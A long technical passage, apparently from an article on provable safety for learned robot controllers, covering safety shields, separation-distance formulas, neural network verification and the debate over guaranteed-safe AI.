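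Because the shield runs so often, it can let the robot work closer to people before it has to brake. A person moving at 2 m/s covers 0.4 m in 200 ms but only 8 mm in 4 ms. One check takes 0.5 ms on average. *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the scheme to any robot that can always reach a state in which it remains safe, such as a mobile robot that has stopped.

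In the simulations, an arm without the shield had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes, and the shielded arm had none. Both reached their randomly chosen goals about 65% of the time. About 10% of the shielded arm's episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary robot, and 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person blocked the way. In a second experiment, where the shortest path always led through the person, the shielded policy learned to go around, while the unshielded policy never learned to reach the goal. All episodes used one recording of a worker, shifted by up to 0.2 m in position and one second in time, so the lack of dangerous collisions is weak evidence about other movements. The safety claim for other movements depends on the proof, which in this version also assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly.

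### Machine-checked proofs for ground robots

A proof on paper can contain mistakes. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera to check each step of its proofs. The prover found 85% of the steps automatically. The researchers supplied the difficult parts, especially the invariants, which are conditions that stay true through every cycle of the robot's control loop.

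In their model, the robot makes a decision and then moves for at most a time ε before it decides again. It may always brake. It may stay put if it has stopped. It may accelerate or choose a new curve only if it is far enough from every obstacle. The model does not specify which curve it chooses or why, so a learned policy can make that choice. For obstacles that do not move, the required distance is

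v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where v is the robot's speed, b its braking rate and A its maximum acceleration. The first term is the braking distance, and the second allows for one more cycle of acceleration, as in Fulton and Platzer's car example.

If obstacles can move at up to a speed V, the distance grows to

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

because the obstacle may approach for as long as the robot takes to stop. With v and V at 1 m/s, A and b at 1 m/s² and ε at 0.05 s, the robot needs 0.6 m to a wall and 1.7 m to a moving obstacle. The theorem for moving obstacles says that the distance is positive whenever v is not zero. Mitsch and colleagues call this passive safety, and they criticize it themselves, since a robot could satisfy it by stopping directly in front of a vehicle that has no room to brake. Their stronger version, "passive friendly" safety, leaves the other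 party enough room to react and brake. For an invented forklift that drives at 2 m/s, reacts within 0.5 s and brakes at 2 m/s², this adds 2 m to the distance.

These proofs apply to a model, so the researchers also use a method called ModelPlex, which derives checks for the running robot from the model by a further proof. One kind of monitor checks that each decision was to brake, stay stopped or accelerate with enough distance, and that no obstacle has exceeded V. If a check fails, the robot takes a fail-safe action such as stopping. A monitor that simplifies the model can raise false alarms, as Fulton and Platzer note, but when it reports no deviation, the behavior is safe. They also describe a version for cases where it is uncertain which of several models applies. It enforces the decision monitors of every model that the observations have not yet ruled out, so the robot stays safe if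 one of those models is correct.

### The protective separation distance

Industrial robot standards ask the same question as the passive safety theorem: how far away must a person be for the robot to stop in time? Suppose a robot moves at v_r = 1.0 m/s towards a person who approaches at v_h = 1.6 m/s. The robot needs T_r = 0.1 s to react and T_s = 0.3 s to brake. The person keeps walking for the full 0.4 s and covers 0.64 m. The robot covers 0.10 m before its brakes act and, at a constant deceleration, another 0.15 m while braking. The two meet before the robot has stopped if they start less than 0.89 m apart. With allowances, the protective separation distance is

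S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + v_r·T_s/2 + C + Z_h + Z_r

C is the distance that a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and Z_h and Z_r are the errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If these allowances add up to 0.3 m, S is 1.19 m. The technical specification ISO/TS 15066 (2016) has a formula with these terms, but it uses the robot's actual stopping distance instead of v_r·T_s/2. ISO added the specification's content to the 2025 edition of its industrial robot standard, ISO 10218.

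The first three terms are Mitsch and colleagues' distance for moving obstacles, with the robot's maximum acceleration A set to zero. The machine-checked theorem therefore supports the formula as long as the robot does not speed up while reacting. If it could accelerate at 2 m/s² during the 0.1 s reaction time, the 0.89 m would become 1.06 m.

The result depends on how fast the person is assumed to move. Thumm and Althoff use 2 m/s. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same group, uses 1.6 m/s. Both cite the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, a standard on where to place safeguards, which uses the higher speed for a hand or arm reaching in at close range and the lower speed for a person walking up from farther away. In the example, assuming 2 m/s instead of 1.6 m/s raises the distance without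 allowances from 0.89 to 1.05 m.

Neither figure is a physical limit. If a person runs at 3 m/s, the robot must start braking at 1.75 m, including allowances. If it starts at 1.19 m instead, and its sensors are exact, the runner reaches it about 0.08 s before it stops, while it is still moving at roughly 0.3 m/s. A runtime monitor would detect that the person is moving faster than assumed, but the robot could only respond by stopping, which it is already doing. An engineer who expects people to run has to put 3 m/s into the formula from the start and accept a robot that stops more often.

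### The price of caution

Thumm and colleagues measured how much different rules slow a robot arm down. They recorded the movements of six people doing five tasks at a table, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, while the robot stood still. They then simulated how far the arm would have got along its path next to those people under each rule, compared with an arm that ignored the people.

| Rule for the robot | Share of path completed | Provably safe under the paper's assumptions |
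|---|---|---|
| Stop whenever a body part is within 1.17 m of the robot's base | 6.8% | Yes |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% | No |
| Stop at the last moment at which a stop before contact is certain | 59.2% | Yes |
| Permit contact, but limit its energy as if the person were always trapped | 82.3% | Yes |
| Permit contact, with separate energy limits for trapped and free body parts | 92.6% | Yes |

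The fixed zone and the last-moment stop both guarantee that the robot is at rest before contact, but the robot completes almost nine times as much of its path with the last-moment stop. It completes so little with the fixed zone because the zone does not depend on where the robot is heading or how quickly it could stop. The slow robot fails the last column because a sharp tool can injure someone even at 0.25 m/s. On a real arm, with people who knew that it was moving, the last-moment rule reached 55.9% and the most permissive rule reached 93.7%, both close to the simulated values.

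The group's newer shield, SARA shield, achieves the best result in the table by changing the guarantee again. It lets the robot touch a moving person as long as the robot's kinetic energy stays below an injury limit for the body part concerned. It uses reachable sets to determine whether the robot could trap that body part against a table or between two links. For a sharp edge against a hand, the limit is 0.02 J if the hand could be trapped and 0.375 J if it can move away. Thumm and colleagues calculated an effective mass of 4.3 kg at one contact point, where these limits correspond to speeds of about 0.1 and 0.4 m/s. In tests with a force-measuring device and a pendulum, no contact exceeded its limit.

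This guarantee requires more assumptions than guaranteeing a full stop does. The shield must have information about every fixed object that could trap someone, and the person must not actively drive a hand into the robot. The limits for sharp tools also depend on human skin being similar to animal dew claws, which reachability analysis cannot confirm.

Caution can also stop a robot entirely, which roboticists call the frozen robot problem. Mitsch and colleagues calculate how fast a robot may pass through a doorway that leaves 0.25 m on either side. If the robot accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s² and decides every 0.1 s, it may pass at 0.63 m/s as long as nothing else moves. If obstacles may move at up to 2 m/s, the robot may not move at all, because it would need 0.42 m of clearance to start. If obstacles are limited to 1 m/s, a gentler robot that reacts faster may pass at 0.12 m/s.

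One remedy is to make the robot responsible only for obstacles it can see. Mitsch and colleagues define a version of passive safety that does this, so someone close behind the robot does not force it to stop. They also prove that the robot can make progress, for example by reaching a waypoint or crossing an intersection. The intersection proof assumes that the other vehicle always keeps some minimum speed, because otherwise it could park in the intersection forever and no safe robot could get past.

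A barrier-function filter can leave a robot stuck even when a free path exists. Suppose the goal lies directly behind a round pillar and the policy always heads straight for the goal. The filter reduces the motion towards the pillar to almost nothing, and the policy never commands sideways motion, so the robot stops in front of the pillar. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyzes such undesired resting points, as well as cases where the filtered robot circles endlessly or drifts away without limit. The safety theorem holds in all these cases. A planner that leads the robot around the pillar would solve the problem in the example, whereas a different α would only change how quickly the robot approaches the pillar.

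Jin, Shinde and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning to Nudge* that a home robot that strictly avoids collisions could never reach past the first row of items in a pantry. They instead define the unsafe event as an object tipping beyond a set angle, 15 degrees in their example, so the robot may gently push things aside. Modeling contact among many objects at once takes too much computation, so they train a barrier function on simulated contact with a few objects, evaluate it for each object in the scene and combine the results into one filter. Their first version treated light, harmless contact as dangerous and often left the robot stalled, so they refined it with further training on contact. If the error in the predicted contact stays below a known bound, a large enough margin in the barrier condition preserves the guarantee. However, the barrier function is learned, and they tested it only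 in simulation.

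## Verifying the neural network itself

Filters and shields work with any learned policy, but the robot may brake often or get stuck if the policy repeatedly outputs commands that they block. An engineer could instead try to prove that the network never outputs an unsafe command.

Such a proof shows that for every input x in a region X, the network's output N(x) lies in an allowed set Y. A verifier is a program that tries to produce either this proof or a counterexample, which is an input in X whose output falls outside Y. It may run out of time before finding either.

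### Bounding the output over a region

Suppose a tiny network sets the speed of a robot that drives towards a wall. Its input is the distance d to the wall in meters. It has two hidden neurons, each of which applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z):

h₁ = ReLU(d), h₂ = ReLU(d − 1), speed = h₁ − h₂

The network commands 1 m/s when the wall is more than 1 m away and reduces the speed in proportion to the distance when the wall is closer. We want to prove that the commanded speed never exceeds 1.2 m/s for any distance d to the wall from 0 to 2 m.

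The simplest method, interval propagation, starts from the input range and computes the range of possible values one layer at a time. If d lies in [0, 2], then h₁ lies in [0, 2] and h₂ in [0, 1]. The speed, h₁ − h₂, is therefore at least 0 − 1 = −1 and at most 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are valid, but the true range is 0 to 1 m/s, and an upper bound of 2 is too high to prove the property. The bound is too high because the method combines h₁ = 2, which requires d = 2, with h₂ = 0, which requires d ≤ 1.

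Branching reduces this error by splitting the input region and bounding each piece separately. For d in [0, 1], h₂ is always zero and the bound is exactly 1 m/s. For d in [1, 2], the bound is still 2 m/s. On a piece of width w in this range, the bound is 1 + w, so three rounds of halving give eight pieces with a bound of 1.125 m/s each. The property is now proved with nine calculations. The number of pieces grows quickly with the number of inputs, and cutting each of nine inputs into eight parts produces 134 million pieces.

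A better method carries formulas through the network instead of intervals. If a neuron's input z ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, its output is at least 0, at least z, and at most u(z − l)/(u − l). For h₂, z is d − 1, so h₂ lies between d − 1 and d/2. Since h₁ = d, the speed is at most d − (d − 1) = 1 and at least d − d/2 = d/2, which is never negative. This gives the exact range, 0 to 1, without branching.

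These straight-line bounds become loose in deeper networks, so verifiers combine them with branching. They split the input region into smaller parts, or split a single neuron into two cases, "z is positive" and "z is negative", and check each separately. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best tools in this annual contest use this method on graphics processors.

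### Why the exact problem is hard

Once every ReLU neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is a linear function and easy to check. A neuron whose input keeps the same sign throughout the region is already fixed. Each of the others may have to be checked both on and off, which can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons may produce about a billion cases.

This growth is probably unavoidable, because ReLU networks can encode 3-SAT, a hard logic problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if this clause fails and 0 if it holds. A network that starts from 1 and subtracts one such neuron per clause outputs 1 only if every clause holds, and a few extra neurons can rule out fractional inputs. A verifier that was fast on every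 network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, which no known algorithm does. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, because it only requires running the network on it. A problem that can encode 3-SAT and has solutions that are easy to check is called NP-complete, and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, describes typical network verification this way. The term refers to the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier.

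VNN-COMP includes 3-SAT networks with known answers, partly because verifiers themselves contain bugs. In 2026 the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote over two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second and had no recorded errors. On most problems, however, the organizers don't know the right answer in advance. They can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so a tool with no recorded errors may still have given false proofs. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is for tools to output proofs that a separate program could check.

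### 780 navigation policies

A group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem applied verification to a real robot, the small, wheeled Turtlebot 3, which has to reach a target without a map. Seven laser beams, 30 degrees apart, measure the distance to obstacles up to 1 m away. The policy network takes these seven readings and the target's direction and distance as input. It has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and chooses among three actions: move forward, turn left or turn right.

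The group trained policies with three reinforcement learning algorithms, DDQN, Reinforce and PPO, and kept 260 from each. All of these policies had reached their targets in at least 96% of training episodes, so success rates were little help in choosing between them.

They then used the verifier Marabou to check six properties of each policy. Three concerned collisions in a single step. One of these, for example, was whether the network ever outputs a forward move when the front beam shows an obstacle close enough to hit and the robot could safely turn away. The other three concerned turning on the spot forever, either left, right, or alternating between the two. Each turn is 30 degrees, the same as the angle between beams, so a turn shifts most readings over by one beam. This let them describe several steps in a row without a map. The policies are deterministic, so a robot that returns to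 the same readings will repeat the same turns.

| Training algorithm | Policies that can collide in one step | Policies that can alternate left and right forever | Full-circle checks that found an endless turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 of 260 | 260 of 260 | 44.8% |
| Reinforce | 256 of 260 | 145 of 260 | 30.7% |
| PPO | 236 of 260 | 214 of 260 | 12.4% |

The last column leaves out checks that did not finish. Of the 780 policies, 752 could collide in one step, and 778 failed at least one of the six properties. The two that failed none were both trained with PPO. One was much more cautious than the other and would move forward only if an obstacle ahead was twice as far away.

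A failed check shows that at least one set of readings leads to a bad action, but not how often the robot would meet such readings. The high success rates suggest that most were rare in training. Still, the group reproduced bad behavior on the physical robot, so the failures were not only theoretical. They also compared the verifier with a gradient-based search, which follows the network's slopes towards bad inputs. The search found 1,421 collision cases where the verifier found 2,126, so a team that relied on it would have missed about a third of them.

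The proofs for the two networks that passed verification do not cover a person who walks into the robot's path, a thin table leg that falls between two laser beams, or a faulty laser reading.

### Feeding the output back

The single-step checks usually took seconds and the two-step checks minutes. A full circle takes 12 steps, so the verifier has to analyze 12 linked copies of the network, and these checks usually took hours. Almost a tenth of the 4,680 checks hit the 12-hour limit, and all of those were full-circle checks.

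Turning on the spot is an unusually simple case. In general, each command changes the robot's position and speed, and these determine the network's next input. Closed-loop verification follows this cycle. It encloses the possible states in a set, bounds the network's commands over that set, uses the equations of motion to enclose the next states, and repeats.

The bounds can get worse with each cycle. Suppose the wall robot chooses a new speed every 0.5 s and starts between 0.8 and 1.0 m from the wall. At this range its speed in m/s equals its distance in meters, so it covers half the remaining distance in each step and never touches the wall. A verifier that uses plain intervals tracks only that the distance is between 0.8 and 1.0 m and the speed is between 0.8 and 1.0 m/s, so it has to allow for the shortest distance combined with the highest speed.

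| Time | True distance (m) | Distance computed with intervals (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.8 to 1.0 |
| 0.5 s | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| 1.0 s | 0.2 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.45 |
| 1.5 s | 0.1 to 0.125 | −0.225 to 0.45 |

After three steps the verifier can no longer rule out a collision, even though it bounded the network's output exactly for each range it was given. All of the error arises because the ranges don't record that low speeds go with short distances. Better tools use sets that keep such relationships. One of them, CORA, from Althoff's group in Munich, uses zonotopes, which are shapes whose coordinates can depend on shared variables. This slows the growth of the error but rarely stops it on complex systems.

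### Checking a learned barrier function

A barrier function avoids the accumulation, because it turns a question about all future steps into a question about one. Suppose B is a function of the state x. The robot stays safe forever if it starts with B(x) ≥ 0 and two conditions hold for every state:

- if B(x) ≥ 0, then x is in the safe set
- if B(x) ≥ 0, then B is also at least 0 at the next state

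For the wall robot, B can be the distance d. The speed is h₁ − h₂ and h₂ is never negative, so the speed is at most d. The next distance is then at least d − 0.5d = 0.5d, which is not negative. This one-step argument proves what the interval calculation could not prove over three steps.

For most robots, nobody can write down such a B, so researchers train a neural network to act as one. Training does not guarantee that the network meets the two conditions. Manganaris and colleagues note that the chosen type of network may be unable to represent any valid B, and that training may fail to enforce the conditions everywhere in the state space. The usual remedy is a loop in which a verifier searches for a state that breaks a condition, researchers continue training with that state included, and the verifier searches again.

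VNN-COMP contains 12 learned certificates of this kind, with the policy and the equations of motion built into the network under test. The verifier has to check both conditions over the entire bounded state space. In 2026 three tools solved all 12, proving six certificates correct and finding counterexamples for the other six. The check is therefore useful, and it is practical for small systems like these, which had two to six state variables and networks of at most about 4,000 parameters.

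The equations of motion can also be a weak point. Another benchmark, on the stability of a simulated quadrotor, replaces the dynamics with a small neural network trained to imitate them. A proof about that system applies to a real quadrotor only if the network's error has a known bound and the proof accounts for it.

### The gap in scale

Neural network verification tools have become much more capable since the first ones appeared. One standard problem set concerns networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network has 300 neurons, and the original checks took between seconds and days, with some never finishing. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 checks with a limit of about two minutes each. Across the main track of the VNN-COMP competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. The competition grew from 8 teams in 2025, as reported in *The 6th International Verification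 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), to 11 in 2026.

| Problem set in 2026 | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned safety certificates | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | 100% |
| Generated images of a vehicle ahead | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 95.2% |
| Small images, fully connected networks | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 to 3,072 | 84.4% |
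| Small photographs, 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 80.0% |

The number of inputs seems to matter at least as much as the number of parameters. But the sets also differ in difficulty for other reasons, and the last set's proposers removed its easiest problems.

The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, which was added in 2022. VLA models use transformers, a different architecture that is harder to bound. The benchmark made specifically for vision transformers dates from 2023, and its two networks have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. Both are shallow and narrow, and one type of layer was replaced so that verifiers might be able to analyze them. OpenVLA, an open VLA model released in 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as VGG-16 and 90,000 times as many as the larger of the two transformers.

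Manganaris and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that many tools handle only shallow or moderately deep feedforward networks, in which data flows straight from input to output. These tools often cannot verify transformers or diffusion policies. The number of state variables is a problem as well as the size of the network. The network that balances Figure AI's humanoid is smaller than VGG-16, but it controls a body with dozens of joint angles and speeds. The verified certificates have at most six state variables.

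### Which images show a hand

A faster verifier would still need a property to check. For the Turtlebot, "there is an obstacle ahead" is easy to express because it means one laser reading is below some number. Suppose instead that a robot arm uses a camera and must stop whenever a hand is near its gripper. The input region X should contain every image that shows a hand there, whatever the pose, glove, skin color or lighting. Nobody has a formula for that set. A second neural network could detect hands, but then the proof would cover only the images in which that network detects one.

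Most proofs about images therefore use a substitute property called local robustness. The engineer takes one photograph, lets every pixel change by a small amount, and proves that the network's answer stays the same. The transformer benchmark lets each pixel change by 1/255 of the brightness range, a single step in an ordinary digital image. If the hand moves by a centimeter, many pixels change by far more than that, so the proof doesn't cover the new image. Kwiatkowska calls for properties based on meaning instead of pixel changes.

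Some researchers describe changes in the scene itself. The MetaRoom benchmark, designed for indoor robots, uses a detailed 3D scan to calculate how an image changes as the camera moves. Its problems cover movements of around 0.01 mm and rotations of around 0.00025 degrees, which are smaller than the shaking of a robot's camera when the robot is standing still.

Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network being verified. In one benchmark, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that control the surroundings, and it draws a matching camera image. The network then estimates the distance from that image. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs, so "every image of a vehicle between 10 and 11 m away" becomes a simple range of inputs. This solves the problem of description only for images that the generator can draw, so the proof does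 not cover fog if the generator never draws a vehicle in fog.

### Proofs about the probability of failure

All the verifiers above search for a single bad case, however unlikely. This test may be too strict to be useful for a robot whose motors sometimes misfire. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker study policies whose commands each have a 0.2 probability of running twice by mistake. The chance that every command runs twice over seven steps is about 1 in 78,000, but a deterministic guarantee must still cover that sequence.

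The MOSAIC algorithm computes an upper limit on the probability of failure. It starts with a box of possible states and splits it until the network outputs the same action throughout each piece. The action runs once with probability 0.8 and twice with probability 0.2, so for each piece, MOSAIC computes boxes that enclose the states that follow in each case. It then repeats the process from those boxes. Any box that touches a failure state counts as a failure.

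The algorithm doesn't track which piece of a box the robot is in, so it uses the limit for the piece with the highest failure probability. If one half of a box has a failure probability of at most 0.04 and the other half at most 0.2, the limit for the whole box is 0.2. Splitting the starting box gives each half its own limit. Bacci and Parker prove that the true probability is never above the computed limit for any starting state in the box.

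MOSAIC was tested on two simulated balancing tasks, a pendulum with two state variables and a pole on a cart with four. The policies had three layers of 64 neurons. For the pendulum, the algorithm found a region of starting states from which failure within seven steps is impossible under the model. The calculations took about 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart, and covered at most seven steps. In the standard version of the cart task, seven steps last 0.14 seconds.

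A limit of 0.04 from MOSAIC is a theorem that applies to every starting state in the box. It isn't based on trials, so it has no confidence level. But it depends on the fault probability, which Bacci and Parker chose for the experiment. On a real robot, someone would have to estimate that probability by counting faults. If commands actually ran twice 30% of the time, the theorem would no longer apply.

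Other methods relax the guarantee. Kwiatkowska describes one that bounds the share of inputs for which a property holds, which is useful when the property fails for some of them. This share differs from a success rate because a policy that acts safely on 99% of possible sensor readings may still fail often if the robot keeps meeting the other 1%. She also presents work that uses a model of the environment learned from data. The model represents its own uncertainty, and the verifier bounds the probability of reaching a goal without hitting an obstacle.

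For larger networks, two tools in VNN-COMP, NNV and n2v, include methods that calibrate their bounds on sampled inputs. These bounds are statistical because they depend on how the samples were drawn, though the tools' developers also call them probabilistic guarantees. Manganaris and colleagues expect researchers who verify robot policies to move further in this direction, accepting weaker guarantees so they can verify larger networks with fewer assumptions about the environment.

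## The dispute over how far proofs reach into the physical world

Every proof about a robot is a proof about a mathematical model of it. Engineers accept such a proof as evidence about the real machine because they have checked its assumptions, such as a minimum braking rate. Some AI safety researchers want to use the same method for all powerful AI systems. Critics answer that it works only where someone can write a good model of the system's surroundings. Both sides are mainly concerned with future AI, but their arguments apply directly to robots, and some of the arguments can already be tested on robots.

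### The proposal

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that engineers can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to define "guardrails", or limits on the actions that can occur. An AI system would have to supply a proof of safety with each action it recommends. A robot arm, for example, would receive a planned motion and a proof that the elbow stays below its limit, and would move only if a checking program accepted the proof. Nobody would have to understand or trust the AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the talk *Provably Safe AI* (2023), Tegmark explained that "provable" here means that the laws of physics rule the harm out.

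The next year, Tegmark and Omohundro joined fifteen other researchers in a broader proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

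Thumm and Althoff's shield for robot arms already has this structure on a small scale. Its world model is the arm's planned path and a person who moves at up to 2 m/s. The specification requires the arm to be at rest before any contact, and the verifier is the check that runs every 4 ms.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. For world models, level 0 is no model, level 1 is a learned simulator that nobody can inspect, level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited, and level 4 is a model formally derived from the laws of physics. Level 5 needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10, with ad hoc testing at level 1 and a proven upper limit on the probability of failure at level 9. A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above, so Bacci and Parker's calculations for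 the balancing pole would qualify, but a record of 95 successes in 100 trials would not.

The argument for going beyond tests is that testers can miss failures and conditions change after testing. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once used to them. A safety record from before that change would no longer apply. They also point to civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

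### The objections

In 2024, Andrew Dickson published a critique of both papers. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has a complete set of symbols and rules for the physical world. In his view, we can at best get guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behavior over short periods.

One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. The proof did not rule out a short circuit in the computer, let alone guarantee a safe landing. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would leave the other 80% in place. He also notes that companies would profit enormously from a proof that a drone or a self-driving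 car cannot crash, and that none has produced one.

Dickson raises two further problems. A precise prediction needs precise data about the starting conditions, which are often harder to obtain than the model. Someone who receives a valid proof about a machine also still has to find out whether it applies to the machine in front of them, with its particular wiring and defects.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a related argument in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He considers even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large for verification tools. He also thinks that using a world model just shifts the difficulty to convincing everyone that the model matches reality closely enough. He would prefer that its builders spend the time listing specific threats and working out whether each is a real problem. The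 mathematician Jobst Heitzig raised the same worry with Omohundro in a 2024 mailing-list exchange, *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, writing that since every model is wrong to some extent, it is unclear what is being guaranteed.

### The replies

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of large models are intractable to analyze. But her guarantees are about what the AI's outputs do in the world model, so they don't require analyzing the weights. This answers the objection, and safety filters for robots already work this way.

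Ammann replies that an approximate model can still support a proof, as long as it errs on the side of caution. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the true value is 20 or 45. Such models also reduce the need for exact starting data. Robot proofs rely heavily on them, including the reachable sets in Thumm and Althoff's shield.

An engineer must still show that the cautious model includes everything that can happen, and one of Ammann's own examples shows why this is difficult. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that imitates the contact between ball and rubber with three extra springs. The robot beats most people, so the simulation is good enough for playing. But a proof would need a certified limit on the simulation's error, and Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified one.

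Proofs that look only a short way ahead are less limiting than Dickson suggests. Ammann describes an arrangement in which a capable but unverified controller runs only while a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety. The verifier then needs to check only a step or two ahead each time. Thumm and Althoff's shield works the same way, with a stop as the backup. The backup must be reliable, however, which is harder to achieve for a two-legged robot than for an arm.

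Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the world model may be wrong and suggest including that possibility in the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each. The robot then meets its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A robot that makes ten decisions per second takes 288,000 steps in an eight-hour shift. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 75% chance of a safe shift. If ε is one in a billion, the figure is 99.97%. The proof cannot supply ε, which someone has to estimate from experience with the robot and its surroundings.

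They also want monitors that detect when the model stops matching reality and switch to a backup. Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed the guarantee. This objection seems too strong against conditional guarantees, because a monitor can check whether their conditions hold.

Omohundro argues that physicists have a complete theory of everything that happens at everyday energies, and that each branch of engineering has models with known ranges of validity. A proof assistant such as Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, could confirm that a bridge design follows the engineers' rules. Critics in the same discussion answered that engineers don't derive these models from fundamental physics and use different approximations for each application. For robots, the critics seem to be right. Engineers measure the grip of a rubber foot on wet tiles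 rather than calculating it from particle physics, and the grip changes as the rubber wears. Omohundro himself says that engineering parameters come partly from experiments.

Another participant asked how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power and drift into a bridge. A model at the level of basic physics would be impossibly large, while a circuit diagram leaves out power supply failures. Omohundro replied that proofs cannot prevent physical failures in general, but engineers can limit how probable they are and how much damage they do. This concedes much of Dickson's point, because the failure rate of a generator or a robot's brake comes from counting failures.

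Both defenders also claim less than their critics sometimes assume. Omohundro wants secure software and hardware first, including robots that operate only under conditions set by formal rules. He says proofs about how self-driving cars should navigate cities are not part of what he and Tegmark propose for the near future. Ammann considers the method best suited to fields with a solid scientific basis, such as power grids, and less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do. By that standard, it suits a robot arm in a factory cell better than a robot that helps in a kitchen.

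Ammann suggests matching a proof to a machine through cryptographic authentication, backed by hardware that reveals tampering. This could confirm which software a robot is running, but it could not detect a worn brake, so the continuing physical inspection that Dickson demands would still be needed.

Someone still has to build the world models, and Ammann expects AI to help people write them. AI has become better at the proofs. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, a later talk with the same title, reports that AI systems succeed in 82% of attempts to write verified code in the programming language Dafny and in 27% of attempts in Lean. But these proofs are about software, and Dickson had already accepted that AI would help there. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, finds that the world models AI systems now learn from data predict well but typically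 leave out operating assumptions, limits on uncertainty and safety constraints. A learned model may include the fact that collisions are more common in poor visibility without supporting any conclusion about what happens when a particular robot's camera gets dirty.

Dalrymple and colleagues also reply to Hatfield-Dodds that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This is an advantage because an engineer can test a written assumption. But writing an assumption down doesn't make it true, so his main objection remains open. How serious that objection is depends on the robot and on what could go wrong.

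### When the robot measures its surroundings wrongly

A proof can absorb a measurement error of known size by adding a margin. Suppose a robot's motors set its speed u towards a wall directly. The barrier condition limits u to αd, where d is the distance to the wall. The robot doesn't have d, only a measurement d̂ that is wrong by at most ε. The true distance is therefore at least d̂ − ε, and the robot is safe if

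u ≤ α(d̂ − ε)

With α = 2 per second, allowing for an error of up to 2 cm lowers the speed limit at a reading of 10 cm from 0.2 m/s to 0.16 m/s. The limit reaches zero at a reading of 2 cm, when the true distance could be anywhere from 0 to 4 cm.

Errors in direction matter too. If the robot drives along the wall at 0.3 m/s and its measurement of the wall's direction is off by 0.1 rad (about 6 degrees), it may be approaching the wall at 0.03 m/s without any sign of this in its data. The margin for this error has to grow with the robot's speed. For a velocity u, a measured direction n̂ to the wall and a direction error of at most e, the condition becomes

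u·n̂ + e‖u‖ ≤ α(d̂ − ε)

In the example, this reduces the permitted speed towards the wall from 0.16 to about 0.13 m/s. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) develops the general theory. Its condition is no longer linear in the command, but it is still convex, so standard software can find the closest safe command efficiently.

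A large enough error can keep the robot out of a doorway altogether, just as fast-moving obstacles can.

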